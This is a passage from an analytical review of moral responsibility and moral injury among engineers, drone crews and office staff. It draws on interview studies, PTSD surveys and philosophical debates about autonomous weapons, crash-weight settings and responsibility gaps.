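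People who worked closer to a product's final use did not necessarily want to know more about it. The technical lead at a company that built virtual-reality services for defence clients was relieved that program managers dealt with the customers, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". He was still sometimes pulled into customer conversations, and the company was changing its process to prevent that. Yet he had thought in some detail about threats to the software, and described how someone might reverse-engineer it and insert material that encouraged a user to kill themselves.

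A researcher on military AI similarly cared mainly about the ethical questions that fell inside his own module. He worried about measurable bias in weapons software and wanted his field to discuss it more, but he was less concerned about bias in his customers' choice of whom to target. Of the participants described, he is probably the closest to an engineer who writes targeting thresholds.

Companies sometimes reinforced these boundaries by giving the ethics work to people who lacked the relevant knowledge. One user-experience researcher talked to customers regularly and thought he could contribute to an ethics assessment, but engineers usually filled in the form. Other teams handed such forms to contractors. One participant said nobody above him had told him to worry about responsible AI or given him time for it.

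### Seeing harm from outside the job

The same people readily recognised harm when they were not acting as engineers. When one participant, who worked on a general-purpose framework, told friends and family that he worked in AI, someone suggested that he was helping drones to kill people. He wondered how much he was really involved, but conceded, "You can't say it's not true because it is true." At work, he could have left the question to whoever used the framework.

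The only woman in Widder and Nafus's study was on a team whose client wanted software to track garment workers' movements. She watched the client's videos, in which people worked from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the software would record someone taking a break as doing nothing. Her team gave the project low priority until the client withdrew. Widder and Nafus suggest that she may have been the only person on the team who looked at the footage.

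These accounts suggest that dividing the work does not remove moral feeling. More often, it seems to keep moral questions out of the working day until a video or a relative's remark brings them back. News of a crash could do the same to an engineer who tunes pedestrian detectors.

Widder and Nafus did not measure guilt or distress. Their participants agreed to spend an hour discussing the ethics of their work, so they may be more reflective than their colleagues. The interview may also have led them to step outside their usual role, so they may think about harm less often than their answers suggest.

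### When the product can injure people

Most of those participants were building general tools or products that had no obvious potential to kill anyone. For *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people at five companies, including a healthcare software firm and a vehicle manufacturer. All six said that considering ethics was useful to their organisation, but that their AI development practices did not take it into account. They thought of harm mainly as physical injury. The healthcare developer felt directly responsible for the well-being of some users, and Vakkuri and colleagues conclude that the potential for physical harm makes responsibility more personal.

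That conclusion rests mainly on one person, and other answers in the study don't fit it well. The AI development lead at the vehicle manufacturer, whose products could presumably also injure people, expressed concern about harm, but the researchers identified no clear motive for this concern. This person accepted a small chance of harm and wanted the system to do less damage than humans would in the same situation. A senior data scientist at a general software company had a personal motive but had taken no action that the researchers could identify. Six interviews are too few to settle whether physical danger makes engineers feel more responsible.

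The healthcare developer also said that strict regulation led the team to think about ethics less, because the requirements "pretty much come as a given". Regulation can force a company to address a danger while also encouraging its engineers to treat the moral question as settled. A hospital's ranking formula could meet every legal requirement without anyone on the team having asked whether its weights were fair.

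The developers placed the main responsibility on users, whatever share they accepted themselves. They expected a doctor, for example, to judge the software's suggestions critically. But they also believed that users would gain little from technical details, so they were relying on people to check a system they didn't expect them to understand. Relying on users is even harder to justify for crash software, because a passenger has no time to check the car's decision and a pedestrian is not a user at all.

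Responsibility can weaken further after release. *Engineers on responsibility* (Drage, McInerney and Browne, 2024) draws on interviews from 2020 and 2021 with AI practitioners and other staff at a multinational technology company. The obstacles to responsibility it identifies include constant change in AI products and businesses, and the difficulty of motivating engineers to do routine maintenance. A crash weight needs such maintenance because new sensors or a new city may change whom it puts at risk. If the engineer who set the weight has changed teams and nobody has taken over the task, the company may keep the old value without deciding to.

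AI systems that write code could make authorship even harder to pin down. Suppose the carmaker's engineer asks one for a routine that brakes for pedestrians and doesn't mention a cut-off. The AI system sets the cut-off at 0.5, and the engineer approves the code without noticing. The die-roll experiment by Köbis and colleagues suggests that the engineer may take less care over a number they didn't have to type. But approving the code is still a decision, and the company's records will probably show who made it. Engineers might feel like the code's authors if they specified it closely, and more like reviewers if they only skimmed it.

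### Blame that falls on the nearest operator

After an accident, people may overlook the engineers and blame whoever was at the controls. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its title from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who had limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

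One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Two workers trying to fix a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes were useless because someone had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier. The control room had no direct display of a crucial water level, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

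Early newspaper reports blamed human error. A presidential commission identified wider problems at the plant, but still wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish points out that the control room's designers had not given the operators the information they needed. The plant's managers had also put up with the clogged pipe for weeks and had workers test the valves in a way that saved time and money.

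Elish sees the same danger with self-driving cars. In 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, faced possible criminal charges when Elish was writing. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Elish chose well-known accidents and studied how people explained them, so the cases do not show how often people blame operators unfairly. Some of the blame at Three Mile Island was fair, because the operators made the accident worse, as Elish acknowledges.

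In Chen and Xie's survey, the public judged the engineers who programmed a robot somewhat more strictly than a repairman. No operator was supervising the robot, so participants had nobody closer to blame, which may explain why the result seems to conflict with the pattern described above. Researchers could test this explanation by adding a supervisor to the story.

An engineer who knows that their misleading display contributed to an accident could feel guilty even if the public never blames them, and guilty again if an operator loses their job over it. Shay's account of moral injury would also apply if the company knew the display was misleading and let the operator take the blame.

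### Whether systematic killing weakens restraint

The organisations discussed so far mostly caused harm by accident. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz consider organisations that intend to kill. They argue that autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, weaken the moral restraint of everyone involved. They rely on the work of the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who studied how people come to take part in mass killing even when hatred is not their main motive.

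Kelman identified three processes. In authorisation, a legitimate authority approves the violence, and participants stop treating it as their own moral choice. In routinisation, the organisation breaks the work into steps, which leaves fewer occasions for moral questions and directs attention to doing each step well. In dehumanisation, participants stop seeing the victims as people, and may also lose the sense that they act on their own values.

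Renic and Schwarz find these processes in several wars. In Vietnam, American leaders measured progress by counting enemy dead, which rewarded soldiers for killing people who might not have been fighters. An intelligence source they quote said that in the American drone programme, a target became "just a 'selector' to an analyst". Barack Obama later said that the programme's machinery had started "becoming too easy", and that he had to impose reforms.

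Renic and Schwarz expect that operators and commanders of autonomous weapons will defer to calculations they don't fully understand, so that the use of a machine itself gives the killing authority. They extend the argument to engineers. System design, programming and the setting of parameters are separate tasks that often fall to different people, and Renic and Schwarz include those who set the parameters among the people the process dehumanises. Someone could spend months reducing the rate at which targeting software mistakes civilians for fighters and hardly ever think of an error as a dead civilian.

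Deane Baker and Kevin Jon Heller, who defend autonomous weapons, reject parts of this account. They argue that people still make the decision to kill, because the weapon only carries out the intentions or rules that humans give it. Renic and Schwarz call such observations "true but incomplete", because engineers train these systems as well as program them, and the systems are unlikely to work consistently as intended in a war zone. If Baker and Heller are right, the engineer's position is more serious, because whoever writes the rules has helped to make every decision that follows from them.

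Ronald Arkin argues that robots can be free of the emotions that cloud soldiers' judgement in battle. Renic and Schwarz accept that rage and fear lead to atrocities, but reply that some of the worst killing in history was cold and organised. They also acknowledge that the laws of war exist because individual judgement often fails. A casualty limit in software could be a rule of this kind, since it would hold however angry the crew became. It may restrain killing if commanders treat it as a maximum, but make killing routine if they treat it as an allowance to use up.

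Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons could relieve soldiers of the burden of killing and spare them moral injury. Renic and Schwarz also expect people to feel less, but fear that this removes a reason to hold back. Neither argument establishes whether some of the burden would pass to the engineers.

Renic and Schwarz argue from history and philosophy, and say explicitly that they are not equating autonomous weapons with genocide. The history makes the danger plausible, but most of their examples also involved hostility, racism or military discipline, so it is hard to tell how much the system itself contributed. Widder and Nafus's interviews give the argument mixed support. The military researcher's narrow concern with bias looks like routinisation, but the man whose friends asked him about drones had not lost his moral sense.

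### Named owners and contact with affected people

If nobody feels responsible for a cut-off, a company could assign it to a named person, as Meta did with code reviews to speed them up. *Why do we do this?* (Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that did this for ethics in the European city government mentioned earlier. After a workshop on the city's ethics principles, the team chose a data scientist as its "Ethics Owner".

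The team planned its work in three-week periods and chose tasks from a shared list. The Ethics Owner turned ideas from the ethics workshops into items on that list, because the team would not otherwise consider them. This was a practical way to give ethical concerns the same standing as other work. A carmaker could likewise schedule a review of the pedestrian cut-off alongside its software repairs, assign someone to it, and define when the review is finished.

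Team members worried that they were using the ethics materials badly and asked the visiting researcher what they were doing wrong. Rattay and colleagues conclude that the city had made no provision for this stress. They studied one unusually committed team without a comparison group, so they could not tell whether its products became safer. Still, their findings suggest that making people more aware of their responsibility can also make them more anxious, at least when they are unsure what the right decision is.

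A named owner also needs the power to act. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025) argues that helping individual technology workers spot ethical problems is not enough, because they often cannot make the decisions and those who can may have financial reasons to ignore their concerns. If a company names an engineer as owner of a casualty threshold but doesn't let them delay a release, the engineer becomes a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for an outcome they had little power to change.

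Another remedy is to bring engineers closer to the people their systems affect. The garment workers' videos changed how one engineer saw a project. Widder and Nafus also describe a team building body-scanning technology who tried it on themselves and shared their intensely personal reactions. The study participant who recounted this thought that trust within the team, not anything the company did, had made it possible to talk about ethics. Widder and Nafus also cite a project led by the researcher Mary Gray, whose team met community health workers weekly for 19 months, and every two weeks for another six months, to create a patient intake form. Few companies would take that long over a form, but a carmaker might reasonably take longer to set a crash weight.

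None of these examples includes a comparison between engineers who had such contact and those who didn't. Meeting only customers might strengthen the tendency to favour passengers that Frank and colleagues found in people who imagined riding in the car, so a carmaker would need to include pedestrians too. Weapons engineers usually cannot meet the civilians near a future target, but they could read investigations of past strikes.

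Widder and Nafus favour a broader approach, taken from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, called located accountability. Suchman starts from the limited view each person has and asks them to take part in working relationships with others who know different things. Ethics checklists, by contrast, often require each engineer to foresee every harm, as though everyone could see the whole chain.

For the pedestrian detector, this could mean the researcher notes that 0.5 was an arbitrary choice. The open-source developer would pass on the warning, and the carmaker's engineer would report back when the model missed pedestrians in testing. Widder and Nafus suggest documents that each recipient can add to, and contracts that require suppliers to provide this information. In the hospital example, the dictation company would have to tell its customers about each update, which might prompt the sepsis company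 to retest its model.

Widder and Nafus acknowledge that better links between companies would not prevent every harm and might still leave out the people harmed. They did not test the approach in a company. It would probably work best for engineers who are ignorant only because nobody has told them, and less well for someone like the defence lead, who welcomed his distance from customers. If the researcher's warning reached the carmaker, the engineer there could no longer say, after a death, that 0.5 had looked like a settled technical detail.

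## Moral injury in people who kill from a distance

Drone crews are the best-studied people who kill from far away. They work in ground stations, sometimes on a different continent from the target, and watch live video before and after they fire. Like engineers, they are safe from the people they put at risk. But crews see those people in close detail and usually know whom they have killed, whereas an engineer may never hear of a victim. Research on crews can therefore show whether physical distance alone protects against guilt, but it is a weaker guide to people who are also separated from a death by years, colleagues and software.

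Most of the studies measured PTSD or exhaustion, though, and a person can have moral injury without either.

### Post-traumatic stress in drone crews

*An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) reports the main US Air Force survey, which 1,084 operators of Predator and Reaper drones answered anonymously, a response rate of 49%. They rated how much each of 17 symptoms had bothered them in the past month, and 47 of them (4.3%) reported a pattern of symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD. The researchers compare this with rates of 10% to 18% among troops returning from deployment, and with the rate of less than 1% found in drone operators' medical records.

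The true rate could be higher or lower. Only 27% of the operators in special operations units responded. Commanders sent the invitations and people could answer at their workstations, which may have discouraged candour. The survey also had no question about whether respondents had killed anyone, and it counted all time spent watching the battlefield as exposure.

Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2019) came closer to the moral question in *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria*, a survey of 715 crew members who had watched at least one traumatic event as it happened. About 44 (6.15%) met the symptom criteria. Predictors included the number of events in which bystanders died and a sense of shared responsibility for a bystander's death. This is the strongest sign in the crew research that responsibility matters as well as fatigue. But distress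 may itself make people feel more responsible, and the study measured PTSD, not moral injury.

Medical records are more reassuring. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) compared 2,856 enlisted drone operators with more than 675,000 other enlisted soldiers who served between 2012 and 2014. Doctors diagnosed PTSD in 3.26% of the operators and 6.87% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for age, combat history, screening and other differences, the operators' risk of a diagnosis was still 34% lower. The records identified people by job, though, so they don't show who had fired a missile and who had only flown reconnaissance.

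There is less evidence from Britain. Because earlier research was mostly American, Phillips, Sherwood and colleagues (2019), in *Occupational stress in Remotely Piloted Aircraft System operators*, gave British operators questionnaires on PTSD, anxiety and depression. Woolley (2025), in *Remotely Piloted Air Systems and Moral Injury*, a thesis by a Royal Air Force officer, describes a 2017 review of the force's health records that found no more mental illness among drone operators than in the rest of the armed forces. Yet operators and their families reported heavier drinking, tiredness and unstable moods immediately before and after a strike. Woolley points out that aircrew often avoid doctors because a diagnosis can stop them flying, so the records may miss people who are struggling.

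Woolley reports that in 2020 an expert group advising British ministers, IMEG, found no increase in diagnosed illness but thought that the cycle of watching, killing and watching again probably breached "normal ethical standards". The group recommended following crews over time to study how killing affects their mental health. In Israel, Gal, Shelef and colleagues surveyed 41 operators for *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (2016). Most had watched battlefield scenes. The operators' average scores for depression and anxiety were well below the diagnostic thresholds.

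*Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on drone warfare and post-traumatic stress. It argues that PTSD in ordinary combat comes mainly from fear for one's own life, while drone operators suffer mainly from what they have done to others. This plausibly explains why crews could have low rates of PTSD and still be troubled. But the review is careless with evidence. It credits Nelson and colleagues with finding that 8.2% of operators developed PTSD within 24 months, which is hard to reconcile with the 3.26% they report over an average of about two and a half years. It also cites them for differences in guilt between strike and surveillance operators, although they studied diagnoses and did not separate the two roles.

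### Exhaustion and emotional distress

Drone crews work long, rotating shifts, and the effects can look like moral injury. In a survey of more than 800 crew members between 2009 and 2011, described in Air & Space Forces Magazine, 46% of Predator and Reaper pilots reported high operational stress. The symptoms were more often linked to long, erratic schedules than to combat. In the 2014 survey, Chappelle and colleagues found that operators who worked at least 51 hours a week, or had spent more than two years at their station, were more likely to meet the criteria for PTSD. Together, the two factors explained only about 3% of the variation.

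Hours are an ambiguous measure, because someone who works longer is more tired but also watches more violence. Researchers could separate fatigue from exposure to violence by comparing crews who work the same hours but carry out different numbers of strikes.

Woolley also describes a survey of 1,094 American crew members in which 10.72% reported high emotional distress and 1.57% reported high levels of PTSD symptoms. The survey had no questions about guilt or shame. Woolley suggests that moral injury could explain the distress, based on a finding from 90 US Marines that moral injury may be five times as common as PTSD. Five times 1.57% is about 8%, not far from 10.72%. But a ratio from 90 Marines may not hold for drone crews, and anxiety, tiredness or trouble at home could produce the same distress.

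### Measuring moral injury

Questionnaires on moral injury measure different things. The Moral Injury Events Scale has nine items about doing or witnessing morally troubling acts and about being betrayed. It mainly identifies what people went through, so a high score doesn't prove lasting harm. Two others, the Expressions of Moral Injury Scale and the Moral Injury Symptom Scale, cover symptoms. Woolley reports doubts about the validity of both and notes that the Expressions of Moral Injury Scale doesn't tie symptoms to a particular event.

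The newer Moral Injury Outcome Scale records what kind of event occurred, then measures shame and loss of trust separately. Separate measures would suit engineers, since one might feel ashamed of a crash weight while another no longer trusts the company that shipped it. Researchers can combine the scale with questions about how well a person is functioning. Woolley calls it a reliable way to diagnose moral injury, which is too strong because clinicians have no agreed threshold for diagnosis. The researchers who developed the scale also made some of the criticisms of its rivals.

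Counting people exposed to potentially morally injurious events can make moral injury look more common than it is. *The role of measurement in moral injury care* describes a survey of 1,232 veterans, health workers and first responders in which 47.3% reported such exposure, but many of them may have recovered without lasting harm.

In *Mechanisms of Moral Injury Following Military Sexual Trauma and Combat*, Frankfurt, DeBeer and colleagues (2018) studied how combat and sexual trauma might lead to symptoms of PTSD and depression in 310 American veterans. The link between combat and symptoms ran partly through acts that veterans thought wrong. For sexual trauma, it ran through betrayal. Shame also linked combat to symptoms, but guilt did not. Shame and guilt scores were so closely correlated (0.82) that the analysis could hardly separate them, so this is only weak evidence against a role for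 guilt. The researchers measured acts, feelings and symptoms at the same time, so they couldn't establish which came first.

Woolley found no objective estimate of how common moral injury is in drone crews. The Special Operations Association of America's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare* describes a proposed US Defense Department study that would assess moral injury, PTSD and burnout as separate conditions.

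### From surveillance to going home

Woolley and others think a sequence of four experiences puts drone crews at risk. The first is getting to know the target. A crew may watch a man for days as he eats, works and plays with his children. *The Distance Paradox*, a study of British Reaper crews, argues that this visual intimacy leads crews to see targets as human again, after a long history of weapons moving fighters further apart. There is good testimony from former operators that they became attached to the people they watched, but none of the surveys described above tested whether longer observation leads to more distress.

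The next step, the strike, has the best evidence. Crews and their families noticed changes around the time of strikes, and the 2019 survey linked symptoms to bystander deaths. Enemark argues in *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury* that the ethics of drone use should include what killing does to the operator. Unlike a soldier under fire, a drone operator can't justify killing as self-defence. Outside drone research, *Risk Factors for Moral Injury Among Canadian Armed Forces Personnel*, based on a survey of 2,941 people, found that among stressful deployment experiences, feeling responsible for an ally's death was one of the strongest predictors of moral injury.

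After a strike, the crew keeps watching. They count the dead, assess the damage and may see relatives arrive. IMEG describes traumatic symptoms in people who killed or observed killing, and warns that they often respond poorly to standard treatment. Because the same people usually fire and then watch, it is hard to tell how much harm each does. Intelligence staff who watch but don't fire would make a useful comparison. Xue and colleagues mention a study in which 12.9% of such staff reported high exposure to combat through their screens, but that figure doesn't show how many suffered moral injury.

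Finally, drone crews often go home on the same day as a killing. They may collect their children from school an hour after it, and secrecy rules forbid them to discuss it. Woolley argues that soldiers who deploy can keep war and family life apart and have comrades who understand, while drone crews have neither advantage. This argument rests mainly on interviews and general ideas about coping. Researchers could test it by giving the same questionnaire to crews who commute and crews who deploy.

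### How engineers' experience differs

| Experience | Drone crews | Engineers who preset a tradeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the people at risk | Watch particular people, sometimes for days | Usually see test cases, statistics or nobody |
| The lethal act | Fire at a known time and place | Set a number that may operate thousands of times |
| The aftermath | See bodies and grieving relatives | Learn of deaths late, from a report, or never |
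| Returning to ordinary life | Move between war and home in a day | Are usually at home or at other work when the death occurs |

Engineers have almost none of the experiences thought to harm drone crews. Like the crews, they are not in danger themselves, but for many of them this has a different meaning. An engineer who sets a crash weight can't claim self-defence, but can say that the car will kill fewer people than human drivers would, which is a better justification.

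Engineers also affect more people than drone crews do, because a casualty limit applies to every strike that goes through the software, not just those one crew carries out. In the invented car example, one change to the pedestrian weight shifted the deaths in a thousand emergencies from pedestrians to passengers. No drone operator has to think of so many deaths as the result of one decision, but the engineer doesn't see the people who die.

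After the invention of the atomic bomb, the philosopher Günther Anders worried that people could be used "like screws in a machine". Renic and Schwarz quote him to describe someone who helps cause effects they can't see or imagine, and would not approve of if they could. On this view, engineers may feel calm because they fail to picture what they are doing, and a detailed account of one death could change that.

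### What engineers might feel after a death

The following predictions are inferences, because the studies of crews did not include engineers.

Guilt is probably less common among engineers than among crews, and it probably usually comes later. A drone operator may be haunted by an image, but an engineer is more likely to keep wondering, for example, whether choosing a different number would have saved someone.

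That question can sometimes be answered. Suppose a car with a pedestrian weight of 1.5 protects two pedestrians and its passenger dies. If the company kept the car's calculations, an investigator could run them again with a weight of 1.0. With that weight, the car would have taken the other path, where the passenger would have been safe and both pedestrians would probably have lived. The engineer would know that the weight they chose had led to this passenger's death. They would not receive a similar report about each pedestrian whom the higher weight had saved, because nobody investigates a crash in which the pedestrians are unharmed.

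Investigations could therefore give engineers a distorted view of their own work. A company that tells its staff about deaths should also estimate how many people the setting saved. Engineers need both totals to judge the setting fairly, even if the estimate might seem like an attempt to excuse the deaths.

In many cases, engineers may be more likely to feel betrayed than guilty. They depend on their employer and its customers to tell them how people use the system and who dies. They might learn from a newspaper that the company had hidden crashes, or that commanders had treated a casualty limit as a quota. Drone crews also have grievances against institutions, such as going without medals and hearing other aircrew belittle their work. Engineers could feel more seriously wronged, because an employer that withholds information also takes away their chance to correct the number.

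The 2019 survey makes it harder to dismiss guilt among engineers. If a sense of shared responsibility contributes to symptoms, an engineer could feel it without having seen a body. But everyone in the survey had watched something traumatic, and feeling responsible may be harmful only in combination with what they saw. Testing this would require people who feel responsible for a death they never witnessed, and engineers are an obvious group to study.

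### Whether autonomous weapons would spare people

The defence analyst Paul Scharre, cited in Alexander's *Conscientious Centaurs* (2025), expects that moral injury would become rarer among soldiers if machines did the killing. He says this would be better from a purely utilitarian point of view, but asks what sort of people would hand such a responsibility to machines.

Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar, in *A Taste of Armageddon*, examine whether armed forces would have a duty to make the exchange. The argument for such a duty goes roughly like this:

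1. Killing in combat exposes soldiers to moral injury.
2. Autonomous weapons could do some of that killing instead.
3. Just societies should prevent moral injury to the people who serve them.
4. Armed forces should therefore replace soldiers with autonomous weapons where they can.

Cappuccio and colleagues work within virtue ethics, which judges actions by the character they express and develop. They treat moral injury as a deterioration of character, and therefore as something a society should want to prevent. But they ask whether autonomous weapons would work better than other remedies, and whether the weapons would damage character in a different way. Soldiers who no longer make decisions about killing could lose the ability to make them well, which is known as moral deskilling. Alexander presents Cappuccio and colleagues as holding that replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons is ethically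 imperative. In their own summary, they are more cautious and refer to "problematic trade-offs" for military virtue.

Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, considers deskilling a real threat. Soldiers acquire many military virtues through practice on the job, so an army that leaves hard decisions to machines could gradually lose those virtues. Human supervisors might then struggle to catch a machine's mistakes, because they would have less and less experience of making such judgements themselves.

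Engineers could lose the same skill or never acquire it. A soldier who has seen combat may know when a casualty estimate looks wrong, but the engineer who writes the threshold may not have that experience. If experienced soldiers become rarer, engineers will also have fewer people to ask.

### Feeling responsible for what a machine does

Alexander, a US Navy officer, doubts that autonomous weapons would spare their operators moral injury. He argues that an operator may become morally "enmeshed" with a weapon and feel responsible for killings in which no human made the final decision.

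The philosopher Bruno Latour held that a person and a tool act together as a unit. A Marine can't control a bullet once it is fired, but still feels responsible for where it goes. Alexander also compares an autonomous weapon to a subordinate. A company commander can't control every Marine once they deploy, but may still feel burdened by a crime that one of them commits.

Alexander's next reason is that soldiers become attached to robots. Bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan named their robots, asked technicians to repair a damaged robot instead of replacing its parts, and sometimes held rituals like funerals when one was destroyed. A few soldiers risked their lives to protect a robot. But these robots saved lives, and grieving for one is different from feeling guilty about what it did. Alexander also cites research suggesting that people may experience a robot they steer remotely as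 part of themselves, but respond to an autonomous one much as they would to a person. If so, greater autonomy could make it easier for an operator to blame the machine.

The last and most persuasive reason is what philosophers call moral luck, where people are judged for things partly beyond their control. Bernard Williams imagined a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should condemn the driver, but most people would think something was wrong with him if he felt no worse than a bystander. Alexander suggests that the owner of a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian would feel much as the driver does.

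The truck driver did not choose anything that made the child's death more likely, whereas an engineer who sets a crash weight deliberately decides how to divide a risk. An engineer who set the weight carefully might still be blameless, but would find it harder to describe a resulting death as an accident that merely happened to involve them.

Alexander acknowledges that the only data come from drone crews, who still make the decision to kill. His prediction that some operators of autonomous weapons will be morally injured is reasonable, but he has no basis for estimating how many. The laboratory experiments with shocks modestly support his prediction, since people who gave an order felt highly responsible even when a robot carried it out.

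*Crisis Governance at the Joints* adds that operators who come to doubt the fairness of a system's criteria may lose trust in the organisation that told them to rely on it. An operator could therefore feel betrayed because of a threshold written by an engineer who might have had the same doubts and been overruled.

### Responsibility in teams of people and machines

In a chapter on responsibility for civilian harm, Kate Devitt of the University of Queensland uses the term "cooked apples" for good people whom an organisation puts in an impossible position, in contrast to the "bad apples" who commit crimes deliberately. Devitt argues that to be blameworthy, a person must understand the situation, be able to act and be free to decide. Someone who supervises a fast and opaque targeting system may meet none of these conditions, but an inquiry may blame them anyway, and they may blame themselves.

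Devitt describes a healthy sense of responsibility as a middle course between disengagement, where an operator feels too little responsibility, and moral injury, where they feel more than their role justifies. Moral injury can arise when an operator becomes an "extreme moral witness", who sees the target's humanity so intensely that harming them becomes unbearable. It can also arise when an operator is in Elish's moral crumple zone and is blamed for the whole system's failure.

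Engineers rarely see the people affected, so they are unlikely to be extreme witnesses. Disengagement looks like the greater danger while they are writing the rule. Whether guilt they feel later is excessive depends on how much control they had. An engineer who chose the weight freely and had good test data may be right to feel responsible. If a counsellor told them otherwise, they might feel that nobody was taking the death seriously.

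The fatal Uber crash in Arizona shows how easily the people who set a system's parameters can be overlooked. Devitt writes that the company had turned down the car's safety settings because the alerts were too sensitive and distracted test drivers. A year before the crash, it had also cut the staff in each car from two to one. The driver had been on her phone and deserved some blame. But reducing the sensitivity was a tradeoff, set in advance, between needless alerts and missed dangers. Neither Uber nor anyone responsible for the safety systems was held liable, whatever those people felt privately.

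Devitt suggests that AI could protect operators by limiting how much disturbing footage each person sees or by dividing it among a team. Someone would have to decide how long an operator should watch a person die, because too much footage could injure the operator and too little could make killing feel unreal. An engineer would have to write that limit into the software, and Devitt thinks each country should first decide how much its soldiers ought to experience.

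A more easily tested proposal is to ask operators whether, at each stage of a decision, they felt responsible and felt free and able to act differently. Researchers could ask engineers the same questions about choosing a weight, reviewing it and approving its release. They might find that nobody felt responsible at a stage where everyone assumed somebody else did.

### Responsibility gaps

A responsibility gap occurs when a machine does harm and no person seems fairly to blame. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* describes four kinds distinguished by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci. The table's example is an invented strike that killed more civilians than its software allowed.

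| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who can fairly be blamed | The commander, engineer and operator all acted reasonably on what they knew |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the decision | Nobody can say why the casualty estimate was so low |
| Public accountability | An explanation from public officials | The military tells the victims' relatives nothing |
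| Active responsibility | Someone aware, able and motivated to prevent the harm | Nobody had the job of comparing estimates with actual deaths |

People can feel guilty even when there is a gap in culpability. The engineer in this example might feel guilty, as Williams's driver does, even though everyone agreed that the engineer had acted reasonably. The lack of an explanation could make the guilt worse, because the engineer would not know whether their own code was at fault. The gap in active responsibility is the easiest to close, since an organisation can give someone the job.

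The philosopher John Danaher sometimes welcomes responsibility gaps, which most writers treat as a problem. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) starts from decisions in which competing moral demands cannot all be met. People cope with such choices by pretending that there was no real conflict, which is dishonest, by passing the decision to someone else, which burdens that person, or by deciding and living with the consequences, which can be painful. Danaher argues that handing the decision to a machine can do less harm, because a machine does not suffer. People gain this benefit only if they accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for the outcome.

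A ranking program could spare doctors from deciding at the bedside which of two patients gets the last ventilator, and they might welcome that relief. But if a team of engineers and clinicians wrote the formula, the doctors have passed the decision to that team as well as to a machine. The team has already made the tragic choice, at least in general terms, and may have to live with it.

Danaher's case is stronger when nobody has ranked the lives. If two patients have equal claims and the program chooses between them at random, its engineers have decided only that the choice should be fair. A system that learned its tradeoff from thousands of past decisions is an intermediate case. No engineer chose the tradeoff, but the engineers could have tested what the system had learned before anyone relied on it.

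### Whether the burden disappears or moves

The argument for sparing soldiers still holds even though some of the burden moves to engineers. Suppose 5% of 1,000 drone operators would suffer moral injury, and autonomous weapons replace them all. If ten engineers write the rules and half of them suffer moral injury instead, the number of people injured falls from 50 to five. The figures are invented, but even if every member of a small team were injured, fewer people would suffer than before.

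The calculation could still mislead a government in two ways. It leaves out the commanders and operators who would remain, some of whom might feel responsible in the way Alexander describes. It also assumes that the number of strikes stays the same. If leaders order more strikes because fewer of their own people suffer, the weapons could reduce moral injury while killing more people, and the reduction would hardly justify the extra deaths.

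Engineers who took on this moral burden would also have less support than drone crews. The US Air Force placed psychologists and chaplains with its Reaper squadrons and gave these staff the security clearances to discuss missions in full. An engineer who works on classified targeting software may be under the same secrecy rules as a drone crew but have no psychologist or chaplain cleared to discuss the work.

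## What engineers and business staff report after harm

People can feel lasting guilt over decisions they made at a desk about people they never met. The best evidence comes from office staff, whose work resembles engineering but rarely causes deaths. Engineers whose products killed people have left only scattered personal accounts. Researchers have also begun to study people who test AI systems for harmful output, most of whom have harmed nobody.

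### Moral injury in office work

For *It's Business*, Nielsen, Agate and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 women and four men who believed they had suffered moral injury while working for a business. All had professional office jobs, in fields such as architecture, banking, marketing and technology. Their experiences lasted 4.3 years on average, and they mostly described steady pressure to do wrong rather than one terrible event.

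Two of the incidents resemble preset tradeoffs. A man who worked in architecture said that during the 2020 lockdown, his company's senior managers estimated what a corporate manslaughter charge would cost if staff caught Covid-19 at work and died. They decided that a few deaths would be affordable and told everyone to come in. At another company, managers asked a human resources specialist to change the pass mark on a psychological test because they didn't want to appoint someone who had passed. An engineer could likewise be asked to change the pass mark on a safety test that a system had narrowly failed.

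Several participants resisted. One filed a formal complaint, and an outside investigator upheld four of its six allegations, but the company did nothing. Another worked for a private education company that pushed parents into paying fees they couldn't afford. She secretly told them to cancel their payments, knowing she could lose her job. Nielsen and colleagues think such efforts may have reduced the harm to others but did little to protect the participants. Participants described guilt, anger, powerlessness and a sense of betrayal, along with depression, sleeplessness and heavy drinking, though none had a diagnosis of PTSD.

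Friends who listened gave some relief, as did colleagues who took over the most upsetting tasks. A lawyer coped by treating her working self as a separate person whose moral opinions nobody had asked for. Others tried to make amends through unpaid work in their spare time, which the researchers call moral repair. Talking to somebody outside the company helped some people realise that they had to leave. Money worries kept others in their jobs, including one man who would have lost his house. By the time of the interviews, 14 of the 16 had left and the other two were looking for new jobs. Some still felt ashamed or had anxious dreams about work long afterwards.

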